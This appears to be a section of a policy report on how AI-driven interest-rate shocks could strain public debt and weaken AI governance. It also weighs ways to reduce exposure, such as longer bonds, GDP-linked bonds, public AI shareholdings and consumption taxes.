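Higher rates reduce lending abroad. From 1976 to 2016, each percentage-point rise in the American real rate was associated with a fall in lending to other countries of about 0.9 percent of US GDP, or around $300 billion at today's GDP, though this estimate rests on only 41 yearly observations. The relationship was similar before 1914 but disappeared between 1918 and 1975, when wars and capital controls restricted foreign lending. *Systemic and Idiosyncratic Sovereign Debt Crises* (Kaminsky and Vega-García,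 2014), which looks mainly at Latin America from 1820 to the Great Depression, classes 63 percent of the defaults as systemic. Those began with a collapse of liquidity and slower growth in the financial centres, lasted longer than the others and cost investors more.

Slower growth in the centres is exactly what an AI boom would not bring, so the reason for a rise in rates should matter a lot. The World Bank's *Financial Spillovers of Rising U.S. Interest Rates* (2023) separates three reasons by looking at what else moves on the same occasion:

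| Why US yields rise | Inflation expectations | US share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Better prospects for the economy | Up | Up |
| Fear of inflation | Up | Down |
| Investors think the Federal Reserve has become tougher | Down | Down |

It then estimates how each kind of rise changed the odds of a financial crisis in developing countries between 1985 and 2018. When the two-year US yield rose by 0.25 percentage points because investors came to expect a tougher Federal Reserve, the chance that an average country would have a debt, banking or currency crisis within a year went from 3.5 to 6.6 percent. A rise caused by better economic prospects lowered the chance of a debt crisis but somewhat raised the chance of a currency crisis.

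*U.S. Real Interest Rates and Default Risk in Emerging Economies* (Foley-Fisher and Guimaraes, 2012) reaches the same conclusion with a different method. Increases in US rates caused by policy sharply raise default risk in emerging economies. Across all increases, however, default risk tends to fall as US real rates rise. On average, a rise of 2 basis points in the ten-year real rate went with a fall of 1 basis point in the extra yield that emerging economies pay, presumably because rates tend to be high when the world economy is doing well.

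On this evidence, a rise in yields caused by optimism about AI is the safer kind, at least while share prices rise with it. But that kind of rise helps poor countries because Americans buy more of their goods and investors feel confident. If AI does work that American firms used to buy from the Philippines or Kenya, US yields and share prices could rise while those countries' export earnings fell, and the data from 1985 to 2018 include no similar case.

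Even when stronger growth causes interest rates to rise, a crisis can follow abroad. The American tightening of 1994 began the benign episode described above and preceded a budget surplus in the United States. The World Bank classes it as mainly a response to a stronger economy, but Mexico had a currency crisis that December. The Mexican government owed nearly $30 billion in short-term bonds linked to the dollar, and its central bank had about $6 billion of reserves left by the end of the year. Mexico needed about $50 billion of promised loans from the United States, the IMF and others to avoid a default, and its output fell by about 6 percent in 1995.

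The probabilities are not very reliable for large shocks. An earlier version of the estimates, in Brookings' *US interest rate increases and crisis probabilities in developing economies*, put the chance of a currency crisis in a given developing country at 78 percent after the rate rises of 2022, but only seven countries had one that year. The data used to fit the model included no rate rise that fast, and the model assumes that risk increases more than proportionally with the size of the shock.

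Developing countries have become more resilient. Reinhart and colleagues' equation, fitted to data up to 2011, predicts some 15 to 20 more defaults between 2012 and 2016 than took place. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the difference to very low interest rates in rich countries and better policy in borrowing countries. Low rates no longer protected borrowers when US rates rose by five percentage points in 2022 and 2023, but Kalemli-Ozcan and Unsal (2023) found that emerging markets still held up, unlike in the 1980s and 1990s. Several poorer states did default, among them Ghana and Sri Lanka. Large middle-income borrowers with local-currency debt and credible central banks therefore look safer than the Latin American case would suggest, but poor countries with dollar debt do not.

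In the model of *Interest Rate Uncertainty and Sovereign Default Risk*, a rise in the world interest rate adds much more to emerging economies' borrowing costs when that rate is volatile. AI forecasts that changed sharply from year to year could make the world rate volatile even if its average hardly changed.

### Limits of the comparison

Four famous episodes are a biased sample because rate rises that governments absorb without trouble are rarely named or studied. Relying on memorable cases will therefore overestimate the danger. Studies of many countries partly correct for this, but they mostly cover developing countries, whose defaults are weak evidence of how lenders would treat the United States or Japan.

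The causes of past shocks also differ from the one feared with AI. Central banks fighting inflation drove the rise after 1979 and much of the rise in 2022, and fear drove it in Greece and Italy. Expected growth explained a good part of the high real rates only in the late 1990s, and even then growth arrived at the same time as the rates or before them. In all four episodes, lenders did not raise long-term real rates years before a boom showed up in output, as people worry they might with AI. It is therefore unknown how patient lenders would be with an indebted government during such a wait. They might be more forgiving than in 2011 because they would be expecting growth, or they might decide that the government would not share in the gains.

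No rich country has grown nearly as fast as in the more radical forecasts while its government borrowed on free markets. In 1999, the best year of the American boom of the late 1990s, the economy grew by 4.8 percent. Japan grew by nearly 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, but it was catching up with richer countries, and its government controlled interest rates and the movement of money abroad. The American economy grew by more than 15 percent a year in the early 1940s, but the Federal Reserve was capping yields and much of the output was weapons. Neither case shows what interest rates lenders would charge if they were free to choose. The boom of the late 1990s is therefore the one decent precedent for growth of 5 percent, and estimates of interest rates at growth of 10 or 30 percent rest on the formula alone.

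## Judging whether a fiscal crisis would weaken the governance of AI

Greece had four prime ministers between November 2011 and June 2012, during its debt crisis. A government in that position struggles to pass any law, and the last step in the argument about AI and public debt is that such a government would also govern AI worse. Nobody has tested this. Governments have run bodies that test AI models only since 2023, and no large state with such a body has had a fiscal crisis since. The claim is therefore inferred from how crises affected other parts of the state.

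A crisis could affect any of the four parts of governance capacity: money, skilled staff, political attention and public consent. Its effect on money would probably do the least harm.

### What oversight costs

The American testing body is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation, lists its budget as $11 million for fiscal 2026 and the request for 2027 as $28 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to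 raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it.

Britain spends more, and its science and technology department planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 until 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). The table compares these sums with US federal interest payments of $1,039 billion in 2026, or about $2 million a minute.

| Item | Yearly cost | Time in which the US government pays as much in interest |
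|---|---|---|
| American testing centre, 2026 | $11 million | 6 minutes |
| American testing centre, 2027 request | $28 million | 14 minutes |
| British institute, planned for 2026/27 | £60 million (about $80 million) | 41 minutes |
| Obernolte's withdrawn proposal | $100 million | 51 minutes |
| Extra defence spending in an AI arms race (Harris and colleagues) | $35 billion | 12 days |
| Generous support for 3 million displaced workers | $127 billion | 45 days |

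Oversight requires inspectors and lawyers as well as testing, but a regulator with a hundred times the American centre's budget would still cost only about a tenth of a percent of the interest bill. Closing it would save a finance ministry in trouble almost nothing. The expensive parts of a state's response to AI are defence and support for workers, and a crisis would put heavy pressure on their budgets.

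Small programmes can still disappear when nobody powerful defends them. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which retrained Americans who had lost jobs to imports, received $633.6 million in 2021 for about 107,000 workers, according to The Center Square. Congress let it lapse in 2022, though there was no fiscal crisis. By contrast, the 2027 budget request would more than double the testing centre's funding, while cutting NIST's budget by 28 percent (excluding projects that members of Congress add for their districts) and ending a $175 million programme for small manufacturers.

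Britain also promised its AI Security Institute more money soon after British real yields had been around their highest in more than a decade. In October the chancellor, John Healey, pledged an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that covers three years, it adds two-thirds to the institute's planned budget.

Congress, by contrast, has not yet approved the American increase. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the stopgap law funding the government expires on 11 December and that negotiations continue. Stopgaps usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, so the centre probably still has about $11 million.

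### Skilled staff

Governments that need savings within weeks tend to freeze hiring and cut pay everywhere, because choosing between offices takes time. Under its rescue programme, Greece agreed to hire one person for every five who left the public service. In June 2013 it closed its public broadcaster overnight, cutting more than 2,500 jobs. In Peru, inflation had destroyed most of the value of tax officials' pay by 1990, and tax revenue had fallen to roughly 5 percent of GDP.

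Blunt rules like these would hurt an AI testing body more than most offices, because its staff can easily find better-paid work. Suppose a body has 100 technical staff, about the size of the British institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced models according to DSIT's latest annual report. If pay cuts push departures to 25 percent a year and the body hires one person for every five who leave, it has 80 people after a year and 64 after two. The remaining staff would have to test rapidly improving models, and rebuilding the team would take longer than restoring its budget.

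Governments do not always protect even staff who plainly pay for themselves. In the CFR podcast, Natasha Sarin said that the US tax agency had lost about 30 percent of its examination staff in the past few years, and that revenue from examinations had fallen by about as much. She put unpaid tax at $700 billion a year. The staff losses were a political choice, made while the government could still borrow freely, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis. But they weaken the argument that a sensible government would spare its AI testers because they are useful and cost little.

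Politics already limits the American centre more than debt does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) calls the centre tiny and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Obernolte's bill would also cap the number of technical experts the centre can hire, and he withdrew an amendment to lift the cap because he did not yet know the right number. Because the centre is so small, a fiscal crisis could not cut much from it but could easily stop it from growing.

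### Political attention

Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July that Congress was debating AI safety and national security but showed no sign of dealing with AI's effect on taxes and spending. A fiscal crisis would reverse those priorities, because ministers and legislators who have to find money equal to 20 percent of GDP within months spend nearly all their time on the budget.

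A fiscal crisis before transformative AI arrives would come at a bad time, because governments would be writing the rules for AI in those years.

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) provides the best evidence on how crises affect government. It combines the results of 827 general elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 systemic banking crises. It compares the five years after a crisis with other years in the same country, allowing for growth and inflation. It also compares recessions that included a banking crisis with those that did not, including very deep ones, to check that ordinary hardship did not explain any differences.

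| Measure | Change in the five years after a banking crisis |
|---|---|
| Far-right vote, 1919–2014 | +4.9 points |
| Far-right vote, 1950–2014 | +3.8 points |
| Far-left vote, 1919–2014 | No significant change |
| Governing parties' vote, 1950–2014 | −4.4 points |
| Opposition parties' vote, 1950–2014 | +3.5 points |
| Number of parties in parliament, 1950–2014 | +1.1 |

The far-right vote rose to about 30 percent above its level before the crisis, and street protests increased from about 1.2 incidents a year to nearly 3. Deep recessions without a banking crisis had much weaker political effects.

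For AI governance, the last three rows matter more than the far-right vote. Weaker governments fall more often. In the years after a crisis, a 14.5-point drop in the governing parties' vote share was associated with about one extra severe government crisis every three years. A bill needs time in parliament even when nobody opposes it. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously in June. Another bipartisan bill, which would make companies report layoffs caused by AI, had been stuck in a Senate committee for about eight months by July.

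The study is an imperfect guide to a fiscal crisis caused by AI. Funke and colleagues deliberately left out sovereign defaults and currency crashes, so their results apply to a debt crisis mainly when it also causes a banking crisis. That is common, because banks hold a lot of their own government's bonds, but it did not happen in Britain in 2022. Their far-right category is broad and includes populist parties such as the UK Independence Party (UKIP). The fall in government support appears only after 1950, so it may depend on how modern party systems work. Almost all the effects had disappeared ten years after the crisis. Most policy areas can recover from a lost decade, but if AI develops as fast as some forecasters expect, those ten years may cover the whole period that matters for governing it.

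### Public consent

Spending cuts can also turn voters against their government. In *Did austerity cause Brexit?*, Fetzer studied the British government's welfare cuts after 2010. Average district spending per person fell by 23.4 percent in real terms between 2010 and 2015, with cuts ranging from 6 to 46 percent across districts. The expected yearly loss from the 2012 welfare reform ranged from £177 per working-age adult in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool.

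Fetzer used this variation in a difference-in-differences design, comparing how support for UKIP, which campaigned to leave the European Union, changed after the cuts in the districts that lost most and in those that lost least. If support would otherwise have moved in parallel in both groups, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the cuts. He estimated that the cuts raised UKIP's vote by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points, and that without them support for leaving in the 2016 referendum would have been at least 6 points lower. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so a third of that effect would have been enough to change the result.

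He also followed individuals over time. People who lost housing benefit because they had a spare bedroom moved towards UKIP and fell behind with their rent. People exposed to the wider reforms became more likely to believe that public officials did not care about them.

The main weakness of Fetzer's argument is its assumption that districts would have moved in parallel without the cuts. The statistician Andrew Gelman found the argument fairly convincing in a 2019 blog post, *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, but pointed out that the poorest districts might have been moving towards UKIP anyway. National economic conditions could also have moved those voters without any local effect of the cuts. He did not see how Fetzer's data could separate these explanations. The individual data help a little, since they show people changing their minds after their own benefits fell.

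Other critics objected that UKIP voters are a poor stand-in for Leave voters, that UKIP's success came from a better strategy, and that its supporters favoured cuts. Fetzer (2019), in *Long read debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit*, replied that about half of UKIP's voters in 2014 thought the cuts had gone too far, and that they were only slightly less hostile to the cuts than everyone else. He found no sign that UKIP had targeted the districts with the largest cuts, but accepted that his data on this were imperfect. One reader noted, more relevantly for a fiscal crisis, that Britain's deficit was about 10 percent of GDP in 2010, so some cuts were unavoidable and the useful comparison is with slower or smaller cuts.

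Britain could still borrow throughout those years, so cuts made to avoid a crisis can damage public consent, as a crisis itself can. But public anger doesn't clearly weaken AI governance. Voters who have lost jobs or benefits may reject official assurances that a model is safe, or they may demand much tougher rules on AI companies. Rebecca Patterson, the podcast's host, thinks AI executives are offering to share their gains because they are losing public support, especially over data centres. A state in crisis could probably still restrict AI, but it would find it much harder to win support for letting AI spread with a promise to compensate those who lose by it, because it could not afford the compensation.

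### Governments that need AI to grow

Even without a crisis, debt could weaken AI governance if a government came to rely on AI to make its debt affordable. Such a government might lose far more revenue by slowing AI down than it spends on testing it. If it had planned on AI adding half a percentage point a year to growth, and a safety rule delayed the gains by a year, GDP would be about 0.5 percent smaller than planned in every later year. For the United States, at current tax rates, that would mean about $28 billion less revenue a year, roughly a thousand times the testing centre's requested budget. A three-month delay would cost about $7 billion a year.

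The more a government owes, the more tempted it is to avoid strict AI laws. A government that owes 50 percent of GDP can borrow a little more if growth falls short of its forecast, but one that owes 130 percent and has told lenders that growth will stabilise its debt has reason to fear that a strict AI law would look like an admission that the plan had failed.

Some of what officials said in 2026 fits this account, including Bessent's remark that growth is the only way out of debt. Patterson found only one growth forecast well above the consensus, a White House Council of Economic Advisers forecast of two years of 4 percent growth. In its budget request, NIST says the testing centre would promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", although the request also funds tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports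 that the administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. If a White House relies on AI growth for its budget, it has a motive to play down a bad test result, and outsiders cannot check the results of a centre that no longer publishes them.

None of this shows that debt caused the administration's attitude. An administration that wanted to beat China and disliked regulation would make the same choices even with no debt. Bessent's remark, as Patterson reported it, was about debt, not AI rules. In Roll Call's account of the June committee meeting, the chairman and Obernolte both wanted more money for the centre but postponed deciding how much, and nobody cited the deficit as a reason not to regulate AI companies.

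So far, the frontier AI bills are evidence against the argument that a fiscal crisis would weaken AI governance. The draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan were leading in June would have overridden many state AI laws. By December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models. Between June and December, the ten-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2002. None of the bills has passed, but higher borrowing costs did not stop members of Congress from proposing tougher rules.

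The November sell-off over data-centre rules also gave governments little reason to fear regulation, because two-year and ten-year Treasury yields fell along with AI shares. Slower AI development may therefore reduce both tax revenue and borrowing costs. But one confusing week is weak evidence, and a country that lenders already distrust might fare worse.

Healey's approach in Britain points to another reason why a government's dependence on AI need not lead to lax rules. HM Treasury argues that AI will deliver growth only if public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled attacks, and it presents security spending as a way to attract investors. A government that expects to pay its debts with growth from AI would lose more than most if a disaster turned the public against the technology. It therefore has a strong motive to prevent accidents that would damage growth soon, but a much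 weaker one to guard against slow or uncertain dangers.

Tax policy could deepen the dependence. Patterson describes a bipartisan proposal to tax AI companies on the tokens they process (the units in which they bill customers) or on their AI revenue, at a rate that rises with unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-off 50 percent tax to create a national wealth fund. Either could pay for support for displaced workers but would make the budget depend on AI companies doing well. If pensions or unemployment benefits relied on that money, a government would find it harder to order a company to stop selling a profitable model. Sarin's preferred tax, a higher rate on the profits of the largest 2 percent of companies, carries less of this risk because its revenue does not depend on one industry.

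### Crises that strengthened the state

Crises have also created some of the strongest regulators. During the Great Depression, the United States set up federal deposit insurance in 1933 and its securities regulator in 1934. It added a consumer finance bureau in 2010, after the banking crash. The euro crisis led governments to give the European Central Bank direct supervision of large banks from 2014. Greece made its tax authority independent of the finance ministry. Peru replaced most of its tax officials in 1991, raised salaries and let the agency keep 2 percent of what it collected. Tax revenue as a share of GDP more than doubled by the middle of the decade.

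In all of these cases, governments fixed the part of the system that had failed. A debt crisis would therefore push a government to reform its budget or its banks, and would improve AI oversight only if people blamed AI for the crisis. They might if AI companies defaulted on their debts and brought down lenders, but the government would then probably tighten rules on AI finance rather than improve tests of AI models.

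Britain offers the closest thing to direct evidence. It founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, about a year after the bond market crisis that led to Liz Truss's resignation as prime minister. That crisis was short and the government could still borrow throughout, so it shows only that a state can recover quickly from a brief shock.

Fees could fully protect a regulator from budget cuts. Britain's financial regulator charges the firms it supervises, and the US Food and Drug Administration has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992. If AI companies earned $100 billion a year from their models, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise the $100 million that Obernolte wanted for the American centre. A fee-funded regulator would still be subject to a government-wide hiring freeze unless the law exempted it.

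Relying on AI companies for help with oversight is risky because they could withdraw it. Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory expects up to £200 million of free use of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government also tests. A government short of money would be tempted to accept more help of this kind. Companies could not withdraw a compulsory fee. A fixed charge for each model tested would be better than a fee that rises with revenue, which would give the regulator a reason to want the companies to sell more.

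## Reducing a government's exposure beforehand

A finance ministry has better options before yields jump than after. Once yields have jumped, new long-term bonds lock in the higher rate, and lenders who doubt the budget won't pay much for unfamiliar securities. Before that, the ministry can change the kind of debt it sells, the assets it owns, the taxes it relies on and the amount it borrows. Each change has an immediate downside, and several would leave the government worse off if AI turned out differently from what the ministry expected.

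### Selling longer bonds

If a government that sells only five-year bonds switches to ten-year ones, it eventually replaces a tenth of its debt each year instead of a fifth. In the earlier example, where the market real rate jumps from 2 to 5 percent, the switch lowers debt after ten years by about 8 points of GDP, or 7 if faster growth arrives in year six.

The cost of issuing longer bonds is the term premium. In the example, each extra 0.1 points of yield on the whole debt adds about 1.1 points of GDP to it over ten years, so a premium of about 0.7 points would cancel the saving even if the shock were certain. At a premium of 0.25 points, the government gains on average only if the chance of the shock is above about one in three. At 0.5 points, the chance must be above two in three. A cautious ministry might pay somewhat more than these odds justify, because the shock would come when extra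 debt did the most harm.

Locking in a real interest rate for ten years looked cheap in early December, when the ten-year inflation-linked Treasury yielded only 0.12 percentage points more than the two-year one. The true premium may be higher. If short-term real rates fall once inflation is under control and average 2.4 percent over the decade, a ten-year bond at 2.93 percent would cost the Treasury about half a point a year more than a series of short-term bonds.

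Long bonds leave a government with more debt than shorter ones if safe rates fall, as they do in the models where workers save because they fear for their jobs. If the market real rate in the example drops from 2 percent to zero, debt after ten years is 117 percent of GDP with ten-year bonds and 112 percent with five-year bonds. The government would probably also be losing wage tax revenue.

Switching from five-year to ten-year bonds also takes time, because the government replaces the old bonds only as they fall due. After one year, only a fifth of the debt would be in ten-year bonds. The US Treasury has recently done the opposite, buying back long bonds to calm the market. The protection against rising rates would also be lost if the central bank bought the new long bonds.

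### Bonds that follow GDP

A government could also sell bonds whose payments rise and fall with the economy. In the simplest design, the sum it owes grows in line with nominal GDP, just as the sum on an inflation-linked bond grows in line with prices, and the holder also receives a small fixed coupon. Take a $1,000 bond with a coupon of 1 percent. If GDP grows by 7 percent in money terms, the government owes $1,070 after a year and pays a coupon of $10.70. If GDP shrinks by 3 percent, it owes $970 and pays $9.70. If all public debt took this form, growth would drop out of the debt equation:

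next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + coupon) + primary deficit

GDP-linked bonds would protect a government whose borrowing costs rose because lenders expected a boom that never came. Lenders would expect to earn their higher return from growth, so if θ is 1, they would have no reason to ask for a higher coupon. If growth then disappointed, they would bear the loss, whereas a government with ordinary bonds would still owe the boom-time rate.

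Lenders would want compensation for that risk. An extra percentage point of interest a year on the whole debt would add about 12 points of GDP to the debt over ten years. The government would also give up the benefit of a boom, which shrinks ordinary debt relative to GDP. Usually it could afford that, but AI might raise GDP while moving income from wages to lightly taxed profits, so the government would owe more without collecting much more. Tying payments to tax revenue would solve this problem, but lenders might not trust a borrower that can reduce its payments by cutting taxes.

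Governments issued almost all past growth-linked securities in debt restructurings, offering a share of future growth to lenders who were taking losses. Bulgaria, Bosnia and Costa Rica did so in the 1990s, Argentina in 2005, Greece in 2012 and Ukraine in 2015. Most of the securities were warrants, which pay extra in good years but don't reduce the government's other payments in bad ones.

Ukraine's GDP warrants paid holders 15 percent of the value of growth between 3 and 4 percent a year, and 40 percent of the value of growth above 4 percent. InVenture's *Ukraine fully retires GDP warrants* explains that payments had no cap after 2025 and that there was no protection if a sharp rebound followed a slump. If the economy shrank by 29 percent one year and grew by 7 percent the next, Ukraine would owe holders about 1.35 percent of GDP, although its economy would still be almost a quarter smaller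 than before the slump. With AI-driven growth of 30 percent, it would owe more than 10 percent of GDP for that year, on securities with a face value of about $3 billion.

According to UNN's *Lengthy negotiations concluded*, Ukraine left its GDP-linked warrants out of its $20 billion debt restructuring in 2024 because of their complexity and the possible size of the payments. In December 2025, it exchanged $2.6 billion of them for about $3.5 billion of new bonds, giving holders about a third more than face value to avoid payments tied to its economic growth. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants* estimates that payments up to 2041 could otherwise have reached $6 billion to $20 billion. The Financial Express' *Ukraine clinches deal to restructure* reports that the top figure assumes rapid growth during reconstruction.

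The market has stayed thin partly because borrowers compile their own GDP figures. In 2023 an English court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion after a dispute over a change in how it measured growth. Each issue also had its own formula, so investors could not easily compare or trade them. Investors may suspect that a government seeking insurance against weak growth expects it. The first large issuer would have to pay investors extra to hold a new and illiquid bond, while later issuers would benefit from the market it had created.

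A simple standard bond from a trusted borrower could overcome some of these problems. Pension funds whose payments follow wages would be natural buyers, as would workers who fear AI but own no shares in it. The US Treasury also paid extra when it first sold inflation-linked bonds in 1997, and that market is now large.

### Owning part of the AI industry

If AI moves income from wages to profits, a government that owns shares receives part of those profits without changing its tax law. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe such holdings as insurance, because their returns stay modest if AI stalls and rise if it transforms the economy. Dynan and colleagues add that companies have ways to reduce their taxes but little reason to reduce payments to shareholders, and that a stake would be harder for politicians to reverse than a tax rate.

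The American proposals differ mainly in size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their shares to a US public fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon 2026). Bernie Sanders's bill would make the largest AI companies pay a 50 percent tax in stock, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Sanders). If that stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion, and a 5 percent stake in them would be worth $700 billion, or 2.2 percent of GDP.

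If the shares earned 4 percent a year, the 5 percent stake would bring in $28 billion, about ten days of federal interest payments. The 50 percent stake would bring in $280 billion, a little over a quarter of the yearly interest bill. A small stake matters only if AI companies become far more valuable. If their value rose fivefold, the 5 percent stake would gain $2.8 trillion, nearly 9 percent of today's GDP.

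That gain helps with public debt only if the government keeps it. Sanders's fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and spend on education, health care and housing (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). The bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and Mollenkamp considers it unlikely to pass. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional (summarised in IANS, 2026, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*).

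A government that buys shares with borrowed money is making a bet, as Japan's government has done for decades. If the United States borrowed 2 percent of GDP to buy AI shares and they halved in value, it would lose 1 percent of GDP just as its capital gains tax revenue was falling. Dynan and colleagues also warn that counting expected share returns in budget forecasts without allowing for risk could encourage politicians to spend money that might never arrive. A fund that bought only listed shares would miss the gains companies made before they listed.

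The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would own shares in companies it regulates. Sanders's bill would give it voting rights and board seats. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same conflict even for the smaller stake in Altman's proposal. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits. A passive fund without voting rights would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because a strict safety rule could still lower the value of the public's shares.

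Foreign AI shares are one of the few direct hedges for a country whose interest rates rise because of an AI boom abroad. In the earlier example, where debt was 140 percent of GDP, a two-point rise in real rates eventually cost 2.8 percent of GDP a year. If a fund worth 10 percent of GDP doubled in value, the gain would cover between three and four years of that cost. Such a country should buy the shares with existing reserves or public pension savings instead of borrowing, since more debt would make a run by its lenders more likely.

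### Taxing consumption and profits instead of wages

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government can raise from wages as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the share of income that goes to workers, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes take more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, wage taxes can raise at most 46 percent of output. If the workers' share falls to 10 percent, the maximum is below 10 percent of output. American governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of GDP in tax, and wage taxes alone could no longer raise that much once the workers' share fell below about 29 percent. Raising it at that share would require a tax rate of 87 percent, so in practice wage taxes would fall short while the workers' share was still much higher.

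They recommend relying more on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. A steady consumption tax works like a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth. A rate of 25 percent on top of prices, for example, takes the same share as a 20 percent tax on both. A steady consumption tax doesn't discourage investment, because a dollar of profit faces the same rate whether its owner spends it now or later. It also reaches unspent profits from before the tax existed, which Dynan and colleagues see as an advantage if politicians act late.

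The cost of a consumption tax falls on people who have already paid tax on their savings, including pensioners and domestic bondholders. A sudden large increase would therefore hurt some of the lenders a government needs, which is a reason to start early with a low rate. Each percentage point of a broad American consumption tax would raise about 0.67 percent of GDP. In the earlier example, moving 10 percent of GDP from wages to profits cost the federal government about 1.1 percent of GDP a year, so a rate of under 2 percent would replace the lost revenue. Replacing all American taxes would take a rate of 37.5 percent.

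Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the return an investor needs from anything above it. If an investor would build a data centre for a return of 8 percent and earns 20, a tax on the other 12 points won't stop the project, but a tax on the first 8 might. The two are hard to tell apart because a high return may be the reward for a risk that paid off. They would therefore tax AI services only when households buy them, and leave taxes on computing hardware until much later, when AI systems might use most of what the economy produces for purposes other than human consumption. In their simplest model of that stage, the best tax is about 4 percent of the value of AI capital each year. If that capital were worth two years of output, the tax would raise 8 percent of GDP a year.

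Korinek (2026) has a possible conflict of interest. His slides for a Bank of England talk, *Transformative AI*, list an affiliation with the Anthropic Institute and state that the views are his own. Advice against taxing ordinary returns on AI investment is in AI companies' interest, though economists made the same argument decades before modern AI.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, accepts that consumption taxes will probably grow but thinks the change is less dramatic than Korinek and Lockwood imply. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and tax breaks for saving make the American income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. He would give priority to displaced workers, and he doubts that the basic income Korinek and Lockwood favour would help societies adjust well. He would rather subsidise work, including work that pays little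 or nothing today. He also defends taxes on capital because they make the tax system legitimate to voters, which he thinks can outweigh the lost investment. He doubts that humans could tax AI at all if they no longer controlled it.

The disagreement over displaced workers matters more to a finance ministry than the choice of tax, because a consumption tax of a few percent can replace lost wage taxes but can't pay for a basic income. Consumption taxes also raise money if the gains from AI are smaller than expected. Higher taxes on capital raise the most when its owners collect most of the gains, but Dynan and colleagues point out that these taxes reduce investment and that capital can move abroad. Capital flight is a bigger concern for a small country than for the United States.

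### Cutting the deficit early

The debt equation gives the size of the adjustment that would hold US federal debt at 101 percent of GDP, starting from a primary deficit of 2.6 percent:

| Interest-growth gap (points) | Primary balance needed (% of GDP) | Adjustment (% of GDP) | Adjustment in dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6, about the present gap | deficit of 0.6 | 2.0 | $640 billion |
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | $830 billion |
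| +1 | surplus of 1.0 | 3.6 | $1.1 trillion |
| +3 | surplus of 3.0 | 5.6 | $1.8 trillion |

In 2025, Dynan and Elmendorf used a smaller adjustment as an example: 1.5 percent of GDP, then about $450 billion a year. Congress has cut taxes since. Dynan and Elmendorf also cite an estimate that Congress reduced deficits by 2 percent of GDP between 1986 and 1988, so there is a precedent for the adjustment in the first row, though no recent one for the adjustment in the last row.

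The next table shows the debt ratio after ten years in the earlier example under each of three separate measures. In the first, the government has already switched to ten-year bonds at an extra cost of 0.25 percentage points. In the second, all its debt is GDP-linked with a fixed coupon of 1 percent. In the third, it cuts the primary deficit by 1.5 percent of GDP from the first year.

| Measure | No shock | Shock, no extra growth | Shock, 5% growth from year six |
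|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 149 | 130 |
| Ten-year bonds | 129 | 144 | 125 |
| GDP-linked bonds | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| Smaller deficit | 111 | 133 | 115 |

A smaller deficit lowers debt by 15 to 17 points in every case but leaves the government almost as exposed to the shock. GDP-linked bonds remove the exposure but are expensive. Ten-year bonds cost little and narrow the range of outcomes somewhat. Combining the measures would therefore work better than using any one of them alone.

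Lower debt might also reduce interest rates. Dynan and Elmendorf cite estimates that each percentage point added to the ratio of debt to GDP raises long-term rates by 1 to 6 basis points, with recent estimates towards the low end. At 2 basis points, debt 15 points lower would cut rates by 0.3 percentage points. Dynan and Elmendorf also see value in keeping room to borrow in an emergency. US debt rose by a total of more than 50 percent of GDP in two periods totalling seven years, 2007 to 2012 and 2019 to 2021. A government that might have to support millions of displaced workers would want similar room to borrow.

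Governments have a reasonable case for waiting. If AI makes people much richer by 2040, cutting services now takes from poorer people to benefit richer ones. The cuts may also be unnecessary if faster growth fixes much of the budget problem by itself. Dynan and colleagues conclude that standard theory does not show whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits, because AI changes both how much a country should save and how much its people will save anyway. Cuts can also reduce public trust in a government, as in Britain after 2010, and politicians may spend the savings before the shock arrives, as Congress did in 2001.

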